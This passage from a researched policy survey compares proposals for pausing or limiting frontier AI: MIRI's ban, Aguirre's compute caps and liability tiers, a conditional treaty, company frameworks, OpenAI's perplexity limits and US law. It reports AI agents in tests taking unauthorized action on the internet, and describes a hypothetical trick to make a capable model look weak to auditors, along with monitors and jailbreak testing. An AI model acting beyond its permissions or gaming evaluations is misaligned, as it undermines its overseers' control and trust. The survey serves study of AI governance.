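Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They make an exception because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Setting the limit too low would block some useful AI, but they think setting it too high could kill everyone, so they set it well below the level at which they expect danger. When they announced the draft, they said the agreement would in effect halt all work that advances general AI, possibly for decades.

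They also want to act before governments have to police the use of AI as well as its training. An AI that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it might discover algorithms that make up for the missing chips. In August 2025 the authors did not think existing models were obviously capable of this. By April 2026 Leahy and Alfour were writing that AI did most software development tasks.

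Because the agreement leaves existing models in service, each year of delay adds more capable models to the ones governments would have to watch. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centers. The authors believe their plan would have worked if countries had adopted it when they wrote it, but warn that it may not work later.

The plan needs nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, if individual countries set an example, as ControlAI wants, others would have to follow quickly.

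One alternative is a short pause in which AI systems help to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The paper argues that early systems may be too weak to solve it and that stronger ones may be dangerous. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. It favors planning for a pause of decades and letting governments end it sooner if the work goes well.

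MIRI's case also rests on the claim that many experts see around a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. One source is a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and nobody has a record of forecasting such events. But the argument does not depend on the exact figure, since nuclear regulators already impose strict measures against risks that MIRI considers hundreds of times less likely. It does depend on the agreement having a good chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is harder to establish for an agreement that might have to hold for decades.

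### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to hurt industry and financial markets, besides causing the loss of useful AI. The United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. New government powers, including control over large groups of chips and the monitoring of individual researchers, create the risk of authoritarian abuse.

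MIRI considers the present course riskier than its draft agreement because, if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is strong if superintelligence is coming soon, but people who think it is far off or impossible would see new surveillance powers and little gain.

The agreement also leaves the world's AI chips intact so that people can keep using current models. A country that decided to break its promise could therefore start training at once. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they think monitoring would reveal the attempt and other countries would act in time. The draft allows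 those countries to sabotage or bomb the facilities involved as a last resort. Scher and colleagues recognize that such attacks could escalate.

The draft does less to limit progress that does not come from training. OpenAI's o-series models, first released in 2024, get better results by computing for longer when used. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs. Their agreement sets no fixed cap on the computation used to run a model, so a company could train one within the limits and then run it on thousands of registered chips to get better results.

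## Aguirre's compute caps, graded safety standards and liability

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would cap the computation used to run a model as well as the computation used to train it. His training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Few companies would ever reach either cap. Below the caps, he relies on liability law and graded safety standards. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

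Aguirre wants to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as an AI that can do essentially every intellectual task at least as well as the best human experts, without help. Superintelligence goes beyond what experts could achieve even by working together. He relies on the compute caps to prevent superintelligence and mainly on the other rules to prevent AGI.

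### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Generality is breadth, including skill at tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence here means performing as well as a human expert. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is expert at that one job and takes no actions. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, but Aguirre rates it as neither expert nor autonomous.

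People have a way to keep control of an AI that lacks generality, autonomy or high capability. A narrow chess system may surprise its makers with a brilliant move, but it will go on playing chess. The makers of a general system cannot predict even what kinds of things it will do. When a system is passive, a person decides whether to act on its answers. People can control a weak system even if it is both general and autonomous, like a personal assistant of limited ability, because it cannot outdo them. An AI strong in all three properties could replace people outright and design its own successors.

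Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and expects them to deliver almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He concedes that some cures would arrive later without AGI and considers that a real loss. But he argues that people can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, whereas they may not get a second chance if they rush.

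Aguirre notes that strengthening one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an agent. Developers could keep the properties separate by training models to be poor at planning, or by building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either change would remove abilities that customers pay for, so companies would need a legal reason to adopt it.

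### A limit on speed

Aguirre's example caps, counted in 16-bit operations, are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference. The company's 10,000 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need more than six years to reach the training cap. About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the inference cap.

The inference cap limits how far a company can improve a model's answers by running it on more chips. MIRI's draft does not limit this. Speed is also dangerous in itself. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. However loyal they were, she could not keep up with what her company was doing.

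Aguirre's estimates give some idea of what a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow. A model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed, so a system that needed no more computation than that could run at least 10,000 times faster than a human under the cap. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, which a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s, the full amount allowed. The cap would therefore slow down only systems that use a lot of computation for each answer.

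### How to count the computation

Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected an AI's output and calls this set the compute causal graph. The total includes preparing the data, training, fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI wrote some of the training data, that AI's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. Trial models that people looked at and discarded do not count.

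Suppose the company spends 10^24 FLOP training a small model on examples written by a model that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under Aguirre's cap, the small model's total is just over 6 × 10^26. Adding a second teacher of the same size would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^27 and make the small model illegal. MIRI's draft, read literally, ignores the computation behind such examples. Existing rules often ignore it too, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on methods that these rules leave out.

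The method would be hard to apply to text from the web, because a developer can't tell which AI models wrote a page or how much a person changed it afterwards. Aguirre would accept quarterly good-faith estimates at first and later require cryptographic proof of the total compute behind each output.

The same count could restrict agents that work alone for a long time. Aguirre applies the 10^27 limit to the total computation behind any output. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and ran at the maximum speed would reach the limit in 58 days if each step built on the last. If a person significantly changed the model's input, earlier steps would no longer count, though Aguirre doesn't say how large a change is significant.

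Aguirre's definition and his approximation can give different answers for inference speed. A chatbot's conversations with separate customers do not affect one another, so under the definition each has its own speed. The approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster, which could put a very popular chatbot over the cap even if no conversation used more than a few chips.

### From a request to a treaty

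Aguirre's plan, which he calls a "gate closure", begins with the US government asking companies not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Taken literally, the last condition would cover few developers, since the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the vast majority of AI chips. Aguirre may mean chips designed in the United States.

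Within about a year, the United States would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and would introduce a form of licensing through the chips themselves. Clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The governor could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and the chips would stop if it did not renew the licence. One worry about *A Narrow Path* is that a company might hesitate to switch off an expensive system. This proposal addresses that worry because the system would stop without the company having to act.

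The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries outside the agreement and could receive technical help with their own AI. The chips would eventually send reports directly to the agency. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

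To persuade other countries to join, the United States would warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. ControlAI, by contrast, thinks a country should renounce superintelligence whatever others do. The warning is also hard to reconcile with Aguirre's belief that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because a government that agreed with him would not want to carry out the threat, and its rivals would know that.

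### What each tier requires

Below the caps, Aguirre sorts AI systems into risk tiers by how many of the three properties they have.

| Tier | Systems | Required for training | Required for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that limits the risk of major harm; independent audits |
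| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit; cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in RT-1. Its developer can train it freely but may need a safety case to sell it to hospitals. An expert virology model might be just as narrow and passive, but Aguirre would probably put it in a higher tier because its subject is dangerous.

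General chatbots are harder to classify. GPT-4 was strong only in generality, so it would be in RT-1, like the X-ray model. A chatbot that answers at expert level in many fields has two of the properties, which puts it in RT-2. Its auditors must try to make it misbehave, both as outside users and with access to its internal workings. But Aguirre also treats a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Companies build agents by connecting the model behind a chatbot to tools such as a web browser, so a leading chatbot of 2026 probably belongs in RT-3, even if its maker sells it only to answer questions.

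An agent that manages software projects at expert level, and could take on most other office work, is clearly in RT-3. Its developer needs an approved plan before training and a guarantee before release. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a justification for it. The best justification would be a mathematical proof that the system has a certain property, such as that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 such proofs worked for short programs, and he hoped that AI would extend them to much larger ones. Until developers can offer such guarantees, RT-3 amounts to a default prohibition on releasing AGI.

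The tiers' weak point is that they depend on abilities nobody can be sure of before training. A developer might register a run in good faith as RT-2 and find halfway through that the model is strong in all three properties. The developer would then lack the approved plan that RT-3 requires.

Aguirre does not exempt models whose parameters anyone can download, and he wants reviewers to assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. He adds in a note that it would be wise to forbid AI that replicates itself, is designed to escape or can improve itself without human involvement. These prohibitions are close to ControlAI's list, but he does not include them in the tiers.

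### Paying for harm afterwards

A company that needs a licence must get an authority's approval before it proceeds, whereas liability lets it proceed but makes it pay for any resulting harm. Under liability, the company itself has to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

Under ordinary American law, someone harmed by an AI system would usually have to prove that a company was at fault. That is difficult when nobody fully understands the system and several companies helped build it. For AI strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, which would make a company pay even if it had been careful. American law already applies this standard to the transport of explosives and radioactive waste. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. The rules would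 cover developers and the companies that host their models, but not users.

A developer can return to ordinary liability by claiming a "safe harbor". An agency or accredited auditor must first approve a safety case showing that the developer's system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. For a small model, credible estimates of its training compute and inference speed are enough. Aguirre says "small" should mean at most a tenth of the caps, which is 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for inference.

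A safe harbor at 10^26 FLOP would now protect some of the most advanced AI. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The totals could be higher by Aguirre's method if the models learned from other models' output. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation start at 10^25 FLOP, because a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

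Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no one could sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $50 billion sees a 5% chance that its new agent will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $2.5 billion. If it hopes to earn $5 billion from the agent, it has a financial reason to go ahead.

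Aguirre accepts that preventing large-scale risks requires regulation rather than liability. But the European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act into effect, and legislators could clarify liability much sooner, without first writing detailed standards. Once regulation was in place, complying with it could become the safe harbor. Until then, executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop before any harm occurred.

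These additions only partly close the gap. An executive who took the $1 trillion gamble after careful study might not be grossly negligent, and would then face no personal liability. A court order can prevent harm only if someone outside the company learns of the danger and persuades a judge in time.

### Why the caps are a thousandfold apart

MIRI's cap is low because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Aguirre chose a cap above the computation used to train any model by March 2025 and would adjust it as people learned more.

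Aguirre can set his cap so high because he also relies on safety tiers and liability rules. These are meant to handle some powerful and dangerous systems that he says the cap might let through. MIRI proposes no liability rules and wants its cap to exclude such systems from the start. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half of Aguirre's limit and 500 times MIRI's.

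## Allowing development until a danger threshold is reached

ControlAI, MIRI and Aguirre would each stop some AI development before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Other proposals would let developers keep building until evidence showed that a system was too dangerous. Governments or companies would agree in advance on what evidence would require developers to stop.

### The argument for waiting for evidence

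A ban that starts before the danger appears also blocks systems that would have turned out to be safe. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI already speeds up scientific research, helps people find treatments for diseases and strengthens defenses against cyberattacks. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and say that competition between developers helps prevent a concentration of power.

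In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, two models trained with the same amount of computation could differ greatly in danger, yet a compute cap would apply equally to both.

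A conditional rule is also easier to accept for people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to accept MIRI's limits, which would be burdensome from the first day. But they might agree to stop if a model proved able to help amateurs make a biological weapon, because they expect this will never happen.

Evidence that an AI has reached the danger threshold would have to be convincing. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public, then design a test that could produce it. His example is a randomized trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with an AI's help. A written biology exam would be much weaker evidence, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work.

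This approach assumes that evidence of danger arrives in time. For hacking it may, because testers can measure a model's skill on a test network before anyone uses it to attack a real one. Loss of control is harder to detect in time, because the first unmistakable evidence could be the catastrophe itself. By the time a result convinces everyone, a company may also have spent billions on the model, and customers may depend on it.

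### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The most detailed international version comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that outlined the idea in *Time* magazine in 2024. Two of its members wrote the 2025 treaty paper with Samuel Martin. The Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes the proposal as a pause that begins when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, find the risks have become unacceptable.

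A compute threshold would determine which models the treaty covers. Scholefield and colleagues propose no figure. They leave the institutes to set and revise the threshold and decide how to count computation, and the institutes could also add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would make no exception for an international laboratory, whereas Miotti and Wasil proposed letting a multinational consortium train models above 10^24 FLOP.

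Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and governance. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would see at least part of the model's inner workings. With the fullest access, they could examine its parameters and train it further, which can bring out abilities that do not appear under ordinary questioning.

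The security audit would check whether outsiders could steal the model, since a thief who had the parameters could remove its safety filters. The governance audit would cover risk management and "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors assess safety culture at nuclear sites by reviewing documents and asking staff how they think about safety. Accredited private firms could carry out both audits, because these audits are less likely to require sensitive information and other industries have well-established methods for them.

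The institutes could find a risk unacceptable because people might lose control of the model, it might malfunction in some other way, or someone might misuse it. The countries in the treaty would then have to make sure its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues say the United States and China would both need to join.

The paper gives two standards for the institutes' decision. Under the first, they "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Under the second, a pause follows if they determine that it does. If an institute could not tell on day twelve how dangerous the invented company's model was, the run would have to stop under the first standard but could continue under the second.

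The first version amounts to a licensing layer, though Scholefield and colleagues do not call it one. The company would need an approved schedule of tests and could continue only while the institutes remained satisfied. The institutes could also demand a safety case showing that the risk is below a stated number. The paper's example is the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

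Unlike a standing ban, the treaty sets no upper limit on capability, so a company whose models kept passing their audits could eventually build superintelligence. A pause would also apply only to the model that failed, so a competitor with a similar model could continue until its own audit. MIRI's CTB, by contrast, could halt a whole class of runs. The treaty also doesn't restrict research into better algorithms. A company could use a pause to develop methods that brought its next model under the threshold, and the institutes would have to notice this and lower the threshold.

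The treaty also depends on institutes trusting one another. Scholefield and colleagues report that the most sensitive tests require deep access and security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The United States might therefore have to accept a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model is safe. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work. MIRI's proposal would avoid the need for this trust by having American and Chinese inspectors jointly approve each run.

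### Company safety frameworks

AI companies already set their own tripwires in safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it must have in place once a model shows them. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might have to install filters and tighten its security before release. The framework works as a tripwire only if the company must wait until the safeguards are ready.

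In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to stop regardless of what competitors did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for halting development if a model reached the "critical" level before the company had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

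Anthropic now also publishes safety goals with target dates. One goal, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to find them at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to do so. The company set the goal in February with "moderate confidence" and met it in October, almost three months early. Such goals can improve safety, but missing a target date does not halt a training run.

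Around the start of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI says its pause covered the training and testing of its most capable models and put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

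In November Anthropic held back its latest frontier model for six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applied to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it did not require Anthropic to stop training.

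These episodes show that a leading company can pause voluntarily. They are weaker evidence that it would pause against its wishes, since each company chose what to pause and for how long. A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind. Anthropic has asked for federal pauses on training and plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

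### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

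Their yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The less likely it thought the token that actually comes next, the greater its "surprisal". Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the formula, in which p is the probability the model gave to the correct token:

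surprisal = −log₂ p

A token has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2 bits at one quarter, and 3 bits at one eighth. The average surprisal of the tokens in a text is called the loss, so a text containing one of each has a loss of 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, which here gives 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

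OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty about the next token has fallen from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.2. Over that seemingly small drop, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and then to new results in mathematics.

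Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for bad behavior.

Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit stays equally strict as algorithms improve, because a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity no matter how little compute was used to train it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the AI evaluation organization METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. A developer can also track the loss during pre-training and stop before it reaches the limit.

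The proposal is structured like Aguirre's adjustable caps: development is unrestricted up to a limit, and beyond it a developer must show that going further is safe. But Aguirre gives numbers and wants an international agency to apply them, while Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as no number is given, but a first limit just below the perplexity of today's best models would seriously restrict pre-training.

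### Kaplan's reply and the problem of post-training

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would encourage companies to get more out of that stage.

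A measure of pre-training misses much of the progress in OpenAI's models. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to train models with lower perplexity than GPT-4, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the agreement.

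Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Companies would also put more effort into post-training than they did in the period studied if a limit made it the only way forward.

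A limit on pre-training perplexity could steer companies toward reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own and may be riskier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build still smarter AI despite the limit.

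A company could also make a capable model look weak. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

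Comparing companies takes some care even when nobody cheats, because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose a phrase carries 12 bits of surprisal for two equally good models. The one that splits it into four tokens averages 3 bits per token, while the one that splits it into six averages 2. The second appears closer to the limit although it predicts the phrase no better. Measuring surprisal per character on a shared set of texts would largely remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble the texts fairly easily.

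Anthropic's other objection, according to Lorica, is that companies could keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. Someone might steal those methods, or a company might use them all at once when the limit rose. MIRI would restrict research partly to prevent this build-up, and Larsen and colleagues would also limit progress in pre-training algorithms. Larsen and colleagues favor a perplexity limit even without that restriction, if a reasonable third party applies it, because they expect the time gained to be worth more than the time lost to faster progress afterwards.

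### The default in current American law

As of December 2026, American law lets a company begin a training run of any size without permission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a hypothetical run of 2 × 10^25. Developers of covered models with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but neither law specifies a capability at which training must stop.

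SB 53 gives company tripwires some legal force. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, including any promise in it to pause. But the developer can remove the promise by publishing a revised framework and explaining the change, and the fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Altman says the companies agreed to develop standards and best practices for safety, and he wants perplexity to be part of that discussion. On December 3 the White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own tripwire, but the accord does not compel the company to stop.

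Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of AI models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies will write a classified test of a model's hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered and give the government up to 30 days of early access. The developer and the government then help choose "trusted partners" who can use the model first. The order states that none of this creates a mandatory licence.

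Reddy argues that the system is becoming compulsory anyway. A developer that stays out loses its say in who gets early access, and because the test is secret, it has to take part to learn whether its model is covered. In mid-June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not do so reliably, so it withdrew both. A small group of approved cyber defenders then regained access to Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Both restrictions limited who could use a finished model, and neither company needed permission to train one.

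## The case against a standing ban on development

Some writers on AI policy want American companies to stay free to train models without permission, so they reject a default prohibition even with licensed exceptions. One is Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He does not oppose all regulation. He fought the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, after new reasoning models impressed him, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

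### The danger in the controls themselves

A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Dean Ball replied that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, he said he most fears a tyranny in which a small group controls a decisive tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say over its own life. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make that substantially more likely.

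Under MIRI's draft, the officials who monitored chips and researchers would have strict powers over something that much of the economy may come to need. They could deny computing power to an opposition party and call it a safety decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists over a dozen ways a pause could backfire and warns that the machinery for enforcing one could push the world towards totalitarianism. A government that used such powers to make itself impossible to remove would do permanent harm, which some people would consider worse than extinction. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that it removes more danger than it adds.

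Supporters of a ban often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control. But large quantities of uranium have few uses besides bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, much of it private, and an inspector has to learn something about that work to tell whether a chip is doing something forbidden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for checking chips from a distance are still at an early stage.

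The later a ban begins, the more its inspectors need to see. Once catastrophically dangerous models exist, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses or check that chips run only approved models, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The privacy objection to a ban therefore gets stronger as models become more capable, and some models of late 2026 can already hack at an expert level.

Ball also worries that a ban could create a monopoly. He argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do so, and it might become a global government cartel. MIRI's draft bans the development of superintelligence without exception, but Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a globally monitored development project. The monopoly Ball fears could therefore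 still arise, but later.

A ban might also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom points out that a tightly enforced global regime would leave nowhere for development to continue. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps waiting a little longer.

Enforcement could also lead to war. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that saving humanity would justify limited military action against a country that persisted in banned development, or even war if that country escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. They expect that force would rarely be needed, because leaders who understood the danger would want the treaty for their own survival.

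MIRI responds to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that unrestrained development would concentrate power more than a ban, because it could leave a few people at a private company with unrivalled economic and military power. It says a ban would give countries time to create institutions that could handle such power. Scher and colleagues add that the controls have some precedent, since the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. To limit abuse, they propose defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and putting them under multilateral control.

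The comparison favors MIRI if the alternative is one company with an obedient superintelligence, because a government that abused a ban would have weaker AI and its opponents would have a better chance of removing it. But Ball's alternative is several competing companies under moderate regulation, and MIRI's argument does not show that this would end with a handful of people in control. Multilateral control also does little to protect researchers from their own governments. American and Chinese inspectors would protect each government from the other, but they would have little reason to object if the other government spied on its own researchers.

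### The benefits a ban would give up

In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) argues that a ban would sacrifice scientific progress and economic strength on the basis of speculation. AI is already producing breakthroughs in medicine and materials science, and Castro would manage the risks through oversight such as incident monitoring and audits. He also describes current AI systems as tools and not autonomous threats. He wrote that in December 2025, before agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized action on the internet.

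Bostrom accepts that the risk is real and still doubts that a long delay is worth it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Average life expectancy then rises if

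(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He would move quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, since researchers could learn most by testing the actual system. He counts only people alive today, and he says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

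The mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly to this last restriction. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that the calculation ignores future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. He also doubts that many people would accept a substantial risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom does not discuss consent.

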